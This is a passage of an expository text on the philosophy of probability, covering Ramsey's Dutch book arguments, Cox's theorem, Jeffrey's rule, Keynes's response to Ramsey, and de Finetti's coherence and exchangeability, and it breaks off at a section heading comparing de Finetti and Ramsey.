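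Suppose a man believes p to degree 0.6 and also believes not-p to degree 0.6. He considers £0.60 a fair price both for a ticket that pays £1 if p is true and for one that pays £1 if p is false. If he buys both, he pays £1.20 for a certain return of £1. If his degrees of belief were 0.4 each, he would sell both tickets for a total of £0.80 and have to pay out £1. He avoids a certain loss only if the two prices add up to £1.

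It takes three bets to show that breaking the multiplication law leads to a certain loss. Suppose someone believes q to degree 0.5 and p given q to degree 0.6. The law requires him to believe "p and q" to degree 0.3, but he believes it to degree 0.4. He therefore pays 40p for a ticket worth £1 if both are true, and 30p for a ticket worth 60p if q is false. He also sells a bet on p for 60p, which pays the buyer £1 if both are true and is cancelled, with her 60p returned, if q is false. He has paid 70p and received 60p. If both propositions are true, he wins £1 and owes the buyer £1. If q is false, he wins 60p and owes her 60p. If q is true and p is false, no bet pays out. He loses 10p in every case because his winnings always equal what he owes.

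If someone's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, no collection of bets at his own odds can lose him money in every possible case. Each bet has an expected gain of zero, so any collection of them does too, whereas a guaranteed loss would mean an expected gain below zero.

These arguments apply to the beliefs a person has at one time. Ramsey explained "the degree of belief in p given q" as roughly the odds at which someone would *now* bet on p, with the bet valid only if q is true. He warned that this may differ from how strongly that person would believe p after learning q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, an atheist who would start to believe in God if she learned she had a fatal disease, though she does not now think God is any more likely to exist if she is ill. Without a further argument, then, the multiplication law doesn't oblige anyone to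 revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives.

### Could Keynes explain the laws too?

Ramsey thought that he, unlike Keynes, had justified the laws of probability. Treating degrees of belief as a basis for action shows why breaking the laws is a kind of inconsistency. Ramsey found it "utterly obscure" why Keynes's logical relations should obey the same laws. Keynes had put most of the laws into his definitions of addition and multiplication, but those definitions needed an unstated axiom, and he had no explanation of why it was true.

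In 1946 the American physicist Richard Cox published a theorem that explains the probability laws without referring to bets or desires. It rests on three main assumptions about how strongly evidence supports a conclusion.

1. The degree of support is a number.
2. The support for not-a depends only on the support for a.
3. The support for "a and b" depends only on the support for b and the support for a once we add b to the evidence.

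The third assumption is that some rule combines the two degrees of support, without specifying which. Cox noticed that hardly any rule works for three propositions. We can find the support for "a and b and c" by combining c with b and then adding a, or by combining b with a and then adding c, and both routes have to give the same answer. Suppose the rule is to take averages, and the degrees of support are 1 for c, 1 for b given c, and 0 for a given both. The first route averages 1 and 1 to get 1, then 1 and 0 to get 0.5. The second averages 1 and 0 to get 0.5, then 1 and 0.5 to get 0.75, whereas multiplication gives 0 by both routes.

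Cox showed that if the rule is smooth enough, it must be multiplication, perhaps after a change of scale. A similar argument shows that, on a suitable scale, the support for a and the support for not-a add up to 1. Any numerical measure of support that meets his conditions is therefore a probability or can be rescaled into one.

This is a good answer to Ramsey from someone like Jaynes, who built his account of probability on Cox's theorem, but Keynes could not have used it, because he denied that degrees of support are always numbers. It also isn't obvious that the support for not-a should depend only on the support for a, as Cox assumes. In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern constructed a finite example that fits Cox's assumptions but whose degrees of support can't be rescaled into probabilities. To exclude such cases, we have to assume a very rich supply of propositions, with degrees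 of support packed closely together, which is similar to Ramsey's assumption of a rich supply of worlds.

The theorem also does not show that evidential support exists. A personalist can read "degree of support" as "degree of belief" throughout and use the theorem as another argument for coherence. However, it removes one advantage that Ramsey claimed for his theory, since a defender of numerical logical probabilities can now explain why those probabilities obey the laws about as well as Ramsey could explain it for degrees of belief.

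### Evidence that is itself uncertain

Ramsey's theory had another advantage that Cox's theorem does not affect. Keynes assumed that we know our ultimate premises for certain. Ramsey pointed out that a person may think she remembers or perceives something without being sure. This seems to give her some reason to believe it, but on Keynes's theory her degree of belief has to come from an argument whose premises she is certain of, and she hasn't made one. Suppes considers the objection devastating to any general attempt to base uncertain beliefs on certain ones. On Ramsey's theory, a perception or memory can leave a person with a degree of belief between 0 and 1 without any argument, and the laws of consistency apply to that belief as they do to any other.

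He did not explain how the rest of her beliefs should then change. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who is not the Harold Jeffreys of the rule for priors, supplied a method in the 1960s. One of his examples is a piece of cloth seen by candlelight, which looks green but might be blue. If an experience changes someone's degree of belief in E without making her certain of it, her new degree of belief in H should be

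new P(H) = P(H | E) × new P(E) + P(H | not-E) × new P(not-E)

In the art buyer's case, the probability that the painting was forged was about 31 per cent with the telltale pigment, and the same figures give about 3 per cent without it. If she only looks at the painting in poor light instead of having a laboratory test done, she might be 70 per cent confident that the pigment is there. Her new degree of belief in forgery should then be 0.7 × 0.308 + 0.3 × 0.027, or about 22 per cent. If she were certain of the pigment, the formula would reduce to Bayes' rule.

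The method works only if the look does not change P(H | E) or P(H | not-E). It would fail if, for example, she also noticed a suspicious signature.

A defender of Keynes can say that the buyer does have certain evidence, namely that the paint *looks* as if it contains the pigment. On that evidence, the probability that it does might be 70 per cent. Jeffrey doubted that people can always put into words what they have learned from an experience, and it is hard to imagine a sentence that captures everything about the look of the paint that made the buyer 70 per cent sure and not 60. But Jeffrey's rule doesn't explain where the 70 per cent comes from either. The buyer could have applied the rule just as correctly if the same look had left her 99 per cent sure. Ramsey's objection shows that Keynes's account of evidence is too narrow, but it leaves open whether a glimpse can justify one degree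 of belief better than another.

### What a losing bet proves

Critics of the Dutch book argument have asked why losing money should show that a person's beliefs are faulty. The man who would pay 60p for each ticket may never meet a cunning bettor, and he can refuse to bet if he does. He might also buy the first ticket and then notice that buying the second would guarantee a loss. The argument assumes that he values the pair of tickets at the sum of what he would pay for each, which is a claim about his values and not directly about his beliefs. This assumption fails for many goods. Someone who would pay £20 for either of two concert tickets may pay nothing for the second if both concerts are at the same time.

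Ramsey's remark about descriptions suggests a better version of the argument. Two tickets that together pay £1 whether p is true or false amount to a pound. The man values that pound at £1.20 when it comes as two tickets and at £1 when it comes as a coin. He has given one thing two values, which is a fault even if nobody exploits it. Tickets to two concerts held at the same time are not a counterexample, because the second ticket is less useful to someone who has the first, whereas a second small sum of money is worth almost exactly as much as the first.

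The philosopher Alan Hájek raised a different difficulty. A man who considers 60p a fair price will sell at that price as well as buy. If he sells both tickets, he takes £1.20 and pays out £1, so his incoherence also lets him make a sure gain. Hájek answers that incoherence brings a risk of sure loss but no opportunity for gain that a coherent person lacks. Someone who thinks each ticket worth 50p would gladly sell both for 60p each, but nobody could persuade her to buy them at that price.

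Even the improved version has a problem, because the laws give a probability of 1 to everything that follows from logic alone. The arithmetical conjecture discussed earlier follows from the axioms by an enormously long proof, so a mathematician who is only 70 per cent sure of it has broken the laws. She would sell for 70p a ticket that is bound to cost her £1, and anyone who knew the proof could be sure of taking her money. Yet 70 per cent may be a sensible response to the cases that people have checked. Ramsey's laws describe an ideal of consistency that no human can fully reach, and a departure from them doesn't always show that someone has reasoned badly. Keynes had met a similar difficulty and made probability relative to human powers, which Ramsey ridiculed.

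### What choices leave open

Ramsey's method measures belief only if people choose by expected value. Ramsey admitted that psychologists had abandoned this theory of choice, but called it a useful approximation, like Newton's mechanics. The American philosopher Ernest Nagel objected in 1939 that Ramsey's proposal rested on "a dubious psychological theory" (Zappia 2026, *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory*).

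The assumption that people choose by expected value matters even if their choices fit it perfectly. Suppose we describe someone's beliefs by the squares of Ramsey's numbers, so that a coin she considers fair gets 1/4 for heads and 1/4 for tails. Suppose also that she takes the square root of each degree of belief before using it as a weight in her choices. This description predicts exactly the same choices as Ramsey's, but its degrees of belief break the laws of probability. The philosopher Lyle Zynda made a point of this kind in 2000. We cannot determine from choices alone which description is right. Ramsey can say that his is simpler, but Bradley notes that Ramsey offers little justification for the rule of expected value. Bradley considers this a weakness in Ramsey's case for probability as the logic of partial belief.

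Some people have beliefs that their choices wouldn't reveal at all. Critics imagine a monk who has trained himself not to care what happens. He may still think rain more likely than snow, but he values every outcome equally, so β − γ, the denominator in Ramsey's formula, is always zero and the formula is undefined. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that a degree of belief *is* a disposition to choose, but less of a problem if choice is only the usual way of measuring belief.

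Philosophers have also questioned whether ethically neutral propositions exist. Elliott discusses an argument by Jordan Howard Sobel, who didn't care whether the number of hairs on the politician Dan Quayle's head was even, but would have cared in any world where he had bet on it. Elliott replies that Ramsey compares worlds that differ only in the hair, so any bet must pay the same in both. The reply depends on Wittgenstein's theory that the world divides into independent elementary facts, which few philosophers now accept. Elliott then proves new theorems in Ramsey's style that don't need neutral propositions, so this part of the method seems repairable.

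The experimenter with the power of the Almighty is harder to accept. Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who came to believe in such a being would change many of her other beliefs, perhaps including the ones we wanted to measure. Ramsey had made the same complaint about ordinary bets. Elliott reports Bradley's suggestion that we merely ask the subject to choose *as if* the options were available. This disturbs her beliefs less, but it relies on her judgement of what she would do, a form of the introspection Ramsey had hoped to avoid.

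Ramsey himself wrote in a 1929 note that the defect of his essay was to treat partial belief as something for a psychologist to define and measure. He thought this sort of psychology would be unacceptable in a developed science. Russell took the note as a retraction. Zappia finds it too unclear to support that reading, and mentions Maria Carla Galavotti's view that Ramsey was moving towards a particular account of chance without retracting anything.

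Ramsey never claimed much precision for his method of measuring belief. He declined to work out its mathematics fully because that would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two". He also thought that different ways of measuring a belief would probably give somewhat different answers, and compared this with Einstein's discovery that different ways of measuring a time interval give different results.

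Some people's beliefs may not be exact even to two decimal places. Keynes's walker, seeing a high barometer and black clouds, might pay up to 30p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and might sell one for 60p or more, but neither buy nor sell at prices in between. Ramsey's axioms exclude her because they require some certain outcome that she values exactly as much as the ticket. The Dutch book argument doesn't exclude her, because if her prices for dry weather match, so that she buys at up to 40p and sells at 70p or more, nobody can combine her bets into a certain loss. The British statistician Irving Good, one of the first to recognise the importance of Ramsey's theory, took a position that allows for beliefs like hers. According to Zappia, he accepted that probabilities are subjective but denied that they are as precise as people commonly assume.

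## What makes a degree of belief reasonable, and what Keynes conceded

Ramsey thought that a belief could be consistent with a person's other beliefs and still be unreasonable. A man can be almost certain that every yellow toadstool is good to eat, for example, without breaking any law of probability, provided that his other beliefs fit. As Zappia points out, Ramsey wrote in "Truth and Probability" that consistency was "obviously not enough". He used the last part of the essay to look for a further standard. Economists nevertheless later took him to have shown that being rational just means being consistent.

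### Two kinds of logic

Ramsey divided logic in two. The *logic of consistency* consists of formal logic, mathematics and the laws of probability, and it only stops a person's beliefs from contradicting one another. The *logic of truth*, which he also called human logic, concerns how people should think if they want their beliefs to fit the facts. Gerrard explains that Ramsey based this division on the American philosopher C. S. Peirce's distinction between arguments that make explicit what their premises already contain and arguments that reach something new.

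Ramsey thought the two kinds of logic could conflict, so that a person could be inconsistent and still reasonable. The mathematician who is only 70 per cent sure of a provable conjecture is an example, though not one he gave. She is inconsistent, but 70 per cent may be the best confidence she can have if about that share of the conjectures that have passed similar checks are true.

### The yellow toadstool

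People think by general rules or habits, so Ramsey asked which habits would be best for them to have. Suppose someone expects every yellow toadstool he sees to be unwholesome. Ramsey held that the best degree of belief for this habit to produce is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

He said this followed from the meaning of "degree of belief", which for him was tied to action. Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose that 80 in every 100 yellow toadstools cause a stomach ache, that the man values a good meal at 1, and that an ache costs him k. If he believes to degree c that a toadstool is unwholesome, eating it is worth (1 − c) − ck to him, so he eats it when

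k < (1 − c)/c

If c is 0.8, he eats whenever an ache is less than a quarter as bad as a meal is good. This is the right policy, because 100 toadstools would bring him 20 units of pleasure and 80k of pain, so he comes out ahead only if k is less than 1/4. If c were 0.5, he would eat even when k was 0.5, and would get 20 units of pleasure and 40 of pain. If c were 0.95, he would refuse when k was 0.1, though eating would have brought him 20 units of pleasure and only 8 of pain. Only a confidence of 0.8 gives him the right policy for every value of k.

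Ramsey applied the same test to other habits. Our confidence that thunder will follow lightning should equal the proportion of flashes that are followed by thunder. We should trust a certain feeling of remembering according to how often the events we remember with that feeling really happened. Some habits are much more general, such as expecting a generalisation to hold in the hundredth case because it has held in 99. The best degree of confidence is the proportion of all such runs of 99 that continue to the hundredth case.

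Ramsey thought that an opinion taken by itself can be criticised only for being false. To call it unreasonable is to criticise the habit that produced it. If four in five yellow toadstools are bad, someone who confidently eats one and enjoys it had a true opinion, but he also had a bad habit and was lucky. This lets Ramsey explain why he corrected his own estimates by considering what a wise man would think. The wise man has habits that produce about the right confidence, and Ramsey could try to imitate him without perceiving any of Keynes's logical relations.

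### An objective standard that the evidence does not fix

Ramsey's standard is in one sense as objective as Keynes's, because the proportion of bad toadstools doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But for Keynes, the relation between "this toadstool is yellow" and "this toadstool is unwholesome" is the same in every forest, and nobody needs to examine toadstools to know it. Ramsey's best degree of belief might be 80 per cent in one forest and 5 per cent in another, even for a stranger who has the same evidence in both. Her evidence therefore doesn't determine the best degree of belief, and she can't always find it by thinking harder.

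The reasonable degree of belief also depends on the habit. Suppose that only 10 per cent of the yellow toadstools that smell of aniseed are bad. A man who finds one and goes by colour alone should be 80 per cent confident that it is bad, while a man who goes by colour and smell should be 10 per cent confident. Both pass Ramsey's test. The second man's habit is more useful, and Ramsey could say so because he also compared habits with their alternatives. But a habit that takes account of more features is based on fewer cases, and one that took account of everything about a particular toadstool would apply only to that toadstool. The best degree of confidence would then be 1 if the toadstool was bad and 0 if it was not.

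Induction was the habit Ramsey cared about most. He accepted David Hume's argument that formal logic cannot justify it, and thought Keynes's attempt to answer Hume by treating induction as probable inference had failed. In Ramsey's view, someone who never learned from experience would break no rule of logic or probability, but would lack a very useful habit and so have far fewer true opinions. Ramsey called this "a kind of pragmatism", meaning that we judge mental habits by whether they work, that is, whether they lead to true opinions more often than other habits would.

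Bertrand Russell, reviewing Ramsey's essays in 1931, objected that animals also have the habit of induction, and that it very often leads to error. Ramsey's test can answer this objection, since a habit that often misleads should produce less confidence. A worse difficulty is that we have to use induction to find out whether induction works. Ramsey did not think this circle was vicious, because we also have to rely on memory when we test our memories, since we must remember the results, and we still trust memory.

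The comparison with memory is fair, but it doesn't help us choose between habits. A man who always expects the future to differ from the past can use his habit to support itself, just as we do with ours. His habit has nearly always failed, so by his own rule he expects it to succeed next time. Ramsey admitted that we could not prove such a man wrong. He thought induction was reasonable because it does lead to truth, whether or not anyone can prove it. In a 1929 note he applied a similar idea to knowledge, which he took to be a belief that is true, certain and obtained by a reliable process.

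### "Usually" instead of "reasonable"

Ramsey returned to the subject in a short 1928 note, "Reasonable Degree of Belief", which Braithwaite included in the 1931 collection. He first roughly defined a reasonable degree of belief as the proportion of cases in which a habit leads to truth, then listed difficulties with this definition.

One difficulty is that we can't always use the person's actual habit. Somebody may distrust yellow toadstools because the first few she ate were bad, in a forest where nearly all are good. The habit is poor, but she acquired it sensibly. To judge her fairly, we have to look at the wider habit of learning from such experiences, and Ramsey had no rule for how wide a habit to consider.

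Another difficulty is that there may be too few cases. In a rarely played card game, a certain combination of cards may have come up only twice. If it won both times, the proportion of wins is 1, but no sensible player would be certain of winning with it. Ramsey suggested that in such cases we rely on a theory of the world, with its laws and chances, and use the chance it gives instead of the observed proportion. That chance is easy to work out for the card game. The approach fails for induction, which, he wrote, is "not the sort of thing that has a chance", presumably because we need induction to arrive at any theory of chances.

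Ramsey concluded that "reasonable" did not need a precise definition, since no science studies reasonableness and knowing what the word means doesn't make anyone more reasonable. He recommended replacing "reasonable" with "usually", because the vagueness of "usually" is obvious. Asking whether a belief is reasonable then amounts to asking whether what is believed usually happens in such cases.

Ramsey gave an example in which this question has no clear answer. In it, one in ten men of sixty die within a certain period, but all twenty red-haired men of sixty he has known lived to be seventy. The general death rate and his experience of red-haired men support different expectations about another red-haired man of sixty. Ramsey thought he could only consider the evidence and let it act on his mind, and that neither expectation was the really reasonable one.

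This is close to Keynes's case of the high barometer and the black clouds, except that Ramsey expected the mind to settle on some degree of belief anyway. Neither thought that a rule determined the answer. But Ramsey allowed that some cases are straightforward. If one of eight people has a name beginning with A, and we know nothing else that seems relevant, we should all believe to degree 1/8 that it is any particular one of them. Keynes would have derived the same number from the principle of indifference.

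### Keynes's review

Keynes had been defending his theory against Ramsey in private for years. In January 1922, the month Ramsey's magazine review appeared, he wrote to Broad that Ramsey and other young men in Cambridge could raise "very damaging criticisms", but that he was very confident they were wrong. By May 1926 he was less sure, and told F. M. Urban, who translated the *Treatise* into German, that a great deal in it was unsatisfactory and that the ultimate theory might differ considerably from his own.

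He responded in public on 3 October 1931, when he reviewed Ramsey's posthumous collection for the *New Statesman and Nation*. He reprinted the piece in his *Essays in Biography* in 1933. The passage on probability is only a paragraph long, and makes these points in order:

1. Ramsey argues, against Keynes's own view, that probability is concerned with degrees of belief "in some sense", and not with objective relations between propositions.
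2. Ramsey succeeds in showing that the laws of probability are simply rules for keeping our degrees of belief consistent. They therefore belong to formal logic.
3. The basis of our degrees of belief, or what people used to call the a priori probabilities, is "part of our human outfit". Natural selection may have given it to us, and it is more like perception and memory than like formal logic.
4. "So far I yield to Ramsey – I think he is right."
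5. Ramsey was not yet quite successful in distinguishing rational degrees of belief from belief in general. To call induction a useful mental habit is not to get to the bottom of it.
6. In looking for a human logic distinct from both formal logic and descriptive psychology, Ramsey may have been pointing to the next field of study.

Keynes might have been giving up any of three views: that logical probability relations exist, that some probabilities have no numerical value, or that degrees of belief have an objective standard beyond consistency. A person can reject one of these and keep another. Ramsey rejected the relations but had an objective standard in his test of habits, and Good's subjective probabilities need not be precise. Scholars who disagree about whether Keynes "accepted Ramsey's theory" have often treated this as a single question.

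### Whether he gave up the relations

The historian of economics Bradley Bateman has argued since 1987 that Keynes exchanged his objective theory for a subjective one. Bateman's case, which Gerrard sets out in *Keynes, Ramsey, and Pragmatism* (2023), relies mainly on Keynes's 1931 review. Braithwaite had already read the review similarly. The Keynes scholars Anna Carabelli and Rod O'Donnell hold that Keynes kept his theory. Carabelli dismisses the concession as "lip-service". O'Donnell maintains that Keynes conceded only that Ramsey's results follow from Ramsey's axioms, and did not accept the axioms.

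O'Donnell's reading fits the second point in the paragraph well. Keynes writes that Ramsey "succeeds in showing" that the laws are rules of consistency, but only that he "argues" that there are no objective relations behind them. The reading doesn't fit the third point, which comes immediately before the words "So far I yield". That point is that natural selection may have given us our starting probabilities. It isn't a theorem derived from Ramsey's axioms, and it contradicts the *Treatise*, in which rational belief rests on knowledge of a logical relation.

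One can still argue that Keynes kept the relations. Elsewhere in the essay he complains that Russell, Wittgenstein and Ramsey had perfected formal logic until it was "mere dry bones" and excluded most of the principles of reasonable thought usually counted as logical. If formal logic is that narrow, placing starting probabilities outside it concedes less than it seems to, because they might still belong to logic in the older, wider sense. The comparison with perception is also ambiguous, because we perceive things that exist whether or not we look at them, and in the *Treatise* Keynes had compared our awareness of logical relations with seeing that yellow is a colour.

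But if Keynes had wanted to keep his probability relations, he would hardly have described Ramsey's theory as opposed to the view he had put forward, and then yielded without saying that he still held that view. Jochen Runde and John Davis conclude that he gave the relations up. Davis sees this as part of Keynes's wider loss of faith in intuition as a source of knowledge. Their reading is the most natural one, though Keynes's paragraph is too short to prove it.

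### Whether he gave up probabilities without numbers

The review doesn't mention measurement or betting. Bateman acknowledges this, but infers that Keynes accepted numerical probabilities along with subjective ones, because Keynes used mathematical expectation in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), his main work in economics. Bateman points to the eleventh chapter, which he reads as saying that investors weight each possible future return by its probability. Gerrard replies that the chapter never mentions mathematical expectation, and mentions probability only once, in defining the risk that a borrower takes.

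Keynes could have agreed with Ramsey about consistency without accepting that every probability has a number. His diagram of branching paths is consistent even though most of its points have no number, and someone who sets different buying and selling prices for a bet can still avoid a Dutch book.

Later evidence also suggests that Keynes had not accepted that a person's choices always yield a numerical probability. Zappia reports that in 1938, while corresponding with Hugh Townshend about decisions under uncertainty, Keynes was still wondering whether a theory of mathematical expectation could do without the assumption that probabilities are always numerical. The *General Theory* refers to the *Treatise* twice and never to Ramsey. When Keynes explains in it what he means by "very uncertain", he refers to the weight of an argument, not its probability.

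In 1948 Harold Jeffreys stated that Keynes, in his comments on Ramsey, had withdrawn the idea that some probabilities cannot be compared. Good rejected this claim two years later. He allowed that Keynes might have abandoned objective probability relations, but thought the formal system could survive without them as a theory of beliefs less definite than Ramsey's. Runde and Davis likewise think that Keynes kept non-numerical probabilities after giving up the relations. Keynes's letters to Townshend make it very likely that they and Good are right, although his review of Ramsey alone is not enough to show this.

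### Whether he gave up an objective standard

The review shows more clearly that Keynes thought rational degrees of belief differed from belief in general, since he complained that Ramsey had failed to separate them. He also wanted the new human logic to be distinct from descriptive psychology, which only reports how people think.

Marouzi (2024), in *In Search of Lost Reason*, describes an outlook common after the First World War that explained human behaviour mainly by instincts, habits and unconscious drives. On this view, a man became a surgeon because of an instinctive need for violence or a habit of competing with his friends, rather than because he had thought about the consequences of his choice. Keynes's remark about natural selection partly resembles this outlook, but he did not conclude that all the beliefs natural selection gives us are equally good.

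It is less clear what Keynes objected to in Ramsey's standard. Gerrard thinks Ramsey's main influence on Keynes was philosophical, and that it led him to accept Peirce's kind of pragmatism, in which a good belief has to be true to the facts as well as useful. On this reading, Keynes aimed the remark about induction at another American pragmatist, William James, whom Gerrard associates with the view that truth is whatever works, and Ramsey would have agreed with Keynes but had left his own work unfinished.

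The review gives Gerrard some support. Keynes quotes Ramsey's definition of pragmatism and praises his "hard-headed practicality", and the phrase "not yet" suggests that he thought Ramsey was on the right track. But his complaint about induction is directed at Ramsey, who had written that induction is a useful habit and therefore reasonable to adopt. The paragraph does not mention James. Gerrard also relies on the 1926 letter to Urban, in which Keynes expected progress to come from the study of "vague knowledge". But Keynes contrasts vague knowledge with "logical probability proper" in that letter, so he seems to have still believed in logical probability. Carabelli traces Keynes's concern with vagueness back to 1907, when Ramsey was a small child.

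Another explanation is that Keynes understood Ramsey's standard and found it insufficient. He says in the review that Ramsey's useful habits were supposed to lead to truth. But the toadstool test depends on a habit's results, which a person deciding what to believe today doesn't yet have. Runde suggests that Keynes wanted reason to play a larger part than Ramsey would allow in deciding what we ought to believe. In Zappia's similar account, Keynes admired what Ramsey had done for formal logic, but still wanted to know what could justify one person's opinion against another's if both were consistent. Zappia adds that Keynes may have seen Ramsey's reliance on proportions as a return to the frequency theory of probability, which the *Treatise* had attacked.

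If so, Keynes was asking for something that Ramsey no longer thought anyone needed. The collection Keynes was reviewing included the 1928 note, in which Ramsey advised people to stop looking for an exact meaning of "reasonable". Keynes did not say what a better account of induction would be, and his surviving remarks on probability after 1931 are too few to show whether he had one in mind. Ramsey had planned to expand his essay into a book and had drafted several chapters on truth before he died. When economists took up the essay in the 1950s, they adopted the logic of consistency and, according to Zappia, completely neglected the part about truth.

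## Personal probability in de Finetti and Savage

Ramsey thought a man could be consistent in all his beliefs and still be unreasonable, for example about toadstools. Bruno de Finetti, whose theory was otherwise close to Ramsey's, recognised no standard beyond consistency. In *Probabilism*, an essay first published in Italian in 1931, de Finetti (1989) wrote that however someone judges the probability of an event, "no experience can prove him right, or wrong". If it rains tomorrow, the forecast "it will rain" was true, but a forecast of 70 per cent allowed for both rain and dry weather, so neither outcome can show that 70 was the correct figure. He added that no other criterion could show it either.

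### No true probability

For de Finetti, a probability is how confident someone feels that an event will happen, or how surprised she would be to learn that it had not. You would bet at even odds on a coin while it is in the air, and also after it has landed under somebody's hand, when it already shows heads or tails. The probability of 1/2 therefore reflects your ignorance of the result and does not require the result to be undetermined.

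Keynes could accept this, since he held that probability depends on what a person knows. De Finetti anticipated the reply that someone who knows certain circumstances, and no others, ought to give one particular probability. Two balls in a lottery urn, for instance, seem equally likely to be drawn because no known difference between them could influence the draw. But each ball has its own number, so the argument depends on which differences count as influences. De Finetti thought that calling a circumstance an influence means only that learning of it would change our probability. If wars have often followed eclipses, a superstitious man who sees an eclipse becomes more confident that war is coming, and we do not. In de Finetti's view, our disagreement with him about causes is nothing more than this difference in how we respond to the eclipse. We cannot use judgements of influence to establish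 probabilities, because they already are judgements of probability.

This argument works against anyone who hopes to derive probabilities from a neutral list of relevant facts. It is less effective against Keynes, who also explained relevance in terms of probability and thought that people perceive it directly. De Finetti compared probabilities with tastes to suggest that there is nothing to perceive. If someone says that castor oil is the most delicious drink in the world, we may shudder, but he has made no error. The comparison seems weak because liking castor oil involves no unusual prediction, whereas a man who fears eclipses expects wars. If the wars usually fail to come, we would say that he has been wrong. De Finetti could answer that the past failures are facts, but that saying the man will be wrong next time only expresses our own opinion. That makes his position hard to refute,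 though it offers little to a reader who thinks that the failures count against the superstition regardless of how anyone feels.

De Finetti held this view all his life. In the preface to his 1974 textbook, which appears with notes in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, he wrote that probabilistic reasoning is always subjective and merely stems from our being uncertain about something, whether the future, a forgotten past, or the result of a calculation we can't be bothered to do. In a later passage, which appears in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, he dismissed attempts to give probability "firmer" logical foundations as a source of confusion.

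### Coherence

For de Finetti, no single probability could be wrong, but several could contradict one another. He imagined a numerologist who gives the number 7 a probability of 9/10 of coming up in a lottery draw, and 39 a probability of 8/10. The numerologist must then give a probability of at least 7/10 to both coming up, because the chance that 7 is missing is 1/10 and the chance that 39 is missing is 2/10, so the chance that at least one is missing is no more than 3/10. De Finetti was happy to call this man crazy, but considered his reasoning as legitimate as that of someone who thinks all the numbers equally likely.

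De Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, used bets to state the general condition. Someone names prices p₁, …, pₙ for tickets that pay £1 if the events E₁, …, Eₙ happen. An opponent then decides how many of each ticket they will trade, and who buys. If the person has to buy Sᵢ tickets on Eᵢ, with a negative number for a sale, his total gain is

G = S₁(e₁ − p₁) + … + Sₙ(eₙ − pₙ)

where eᵢ is 1 if Eᵢ happens and 0 if it does not. His prices are *coherent* if no choice of the numbers S makes G negative in every possible case. Since the opponent chooses who buys, the person has a reason to name prices that he thinks fair, like a child who cuts a cake knowing that another child will choose the first slice.

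The pair of tickets on p and not-p in Ramsey's Dutch book was a special case of this. If exactly one of n horses must win a race, and the opponent trades the same number S of tickets on each, then the person who set the prices gains G = S(1 − p₁ − … − pₙ) whichever horse wins. The opponent can choose S to make G negative unless the prices add up to 1.

### Exchangeability

Statisticians often speak of a coin whose probability of heads is unknown, and toss it to find out. This is puzzling for a personalist, who takes a probability to be a person's own degree of belief. He can discover his degree of belief by asking himself how he would bet, and he learns nothing about what it was by tossing the coin. De Finetti solved this problem by describing the statistician's opinion without mentioning an unknown probability.

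De Finetti used the idea of *exchangeability*. A person judges a series of results exchangeable if the probability he gives any particular sequence depends only on how many successes and failures it contains, not on their order. Two heads and a tail, for example, must be equally probable in all three orders. Exchangeable tosses need not be independent. Suppose someone is sure that a coin has either two heads or two tails and considers these equally likely. Order makes no difference to him, but one head will make him certain that the next toss will also be heads. Most of us would not judge a beginner's throws at a dartboard exchangeable, because we expect more hits later on.

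De Finetti proved that if someone judges a series exchangeable, and the series could go on for ever, his probability for any sequence with k successes in n trials has the form

P(sequence) = ∫₀¹ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dM(p)

The expression pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the probability of the sequence if each trial succeeds independently with a fixed probability p. The integral averages this over all values of p, weighted by M. For the trick coin, M puts half the weight on p = 0 and half on p = 1. The person therefore bets exactly as if there were an unknown chance p and M were his opinion about it, but he need not believe in such a chance.

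M can also be interpreted in terms of observable events alone. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, explains that M gives approximately the person's probabilities for the proportion of successes in a long run of future trials. Savage also translates talk of unknown probabilities into personal probabilities of observable events. Someone who says he doesn't know a coin's probability of heads, but is sure it is at most 1/2, means that for every n he gives n heads in a row a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ.

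The series has to be potentially endless. If we draw both balls from an urn that holds one white and one black, the two orders are equally probable, but the second ball must differ from the first. No average over fixed chances can produce that result.

Galavotti argues in *The notion of subjective probability* that personalism could not gain credibility among statisticians until exchangeability had linked degrees of belief to observed frequencies.

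### How two gardeners come to agree

If M has a density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, for positive numbers a and b, then after k successes in n trials the probability that the next trial succeeds is

(k + a) / (n + a + b)

The numbers a and b act like counts of successes and failures the person already has in mind. Carnap's rule for two kinds of result is the special case where a and b are equal.

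Suppose two gardeners share a huge sack of seed and judge the seeds exchangeable. One starts with a = b = 1 and is 50 per cent confident that the first seed will germinate. The other starts with a = 1 and b = 9 and is 10 per cent confident.

| Results so far | First gardener | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 80 of 100 seeds germinate | 81/102 ≈ 0.79 | 81/110 ≈ 0.74 |
| 800 of 1,000 seeds germinate | 801/1,002 ≈ 0.80 | 801/1,010 ≈ 0.79 |

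The gap between them falls from 40 percentage points to about 6, then to less than 1. They reach this near-agreement only by each keeping to her own opinions, without perceiving a logical relation between the results and the next seed.

Personalists can therefore explain much of the agreement that Franklin counted in favour of the logical view. Even in Tex's case, they can say that anyone who regards all Texans as exchangeable, and learns that 90 per cent of them are rich, must be 90 per cent confident that Tex is rich. Someone who says 20 per cent can still be coherent, but only by treating Tex as different from other Texans. A defender of the logical view will say that the evidence gives no reason to do that. The two sides still disagree about whether evidence can ever *require* a person to judge things exchangeable.

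The gardeners' agreement depends on three conditions, and a coherent person can fail to meet any of them.

- *They must share the judgement of exchangeability.* A third gardener suspects that the merchant put his best seed at the top of the sack, which is where all 1,000 came from. She may expect most of the rest to fail.
- *Their priors must not exclude the truth.* A fourth is certain from the start that the long-run proportion can't exceed one half. M gives no weight to higher values, and evidence can never restore it, so she will never be more than 50 per cent confident.
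- *There must be enough results for the firmness of their opinions.* A fifth starts with a = 1,000 and b = 9,000. She is 10 per cent confident at first, like the pessimist, but after 800 successes in 1,000 she has reached only 1,800/11,000, or about 16 per cent.

### Where de Finetti and Ramsey part

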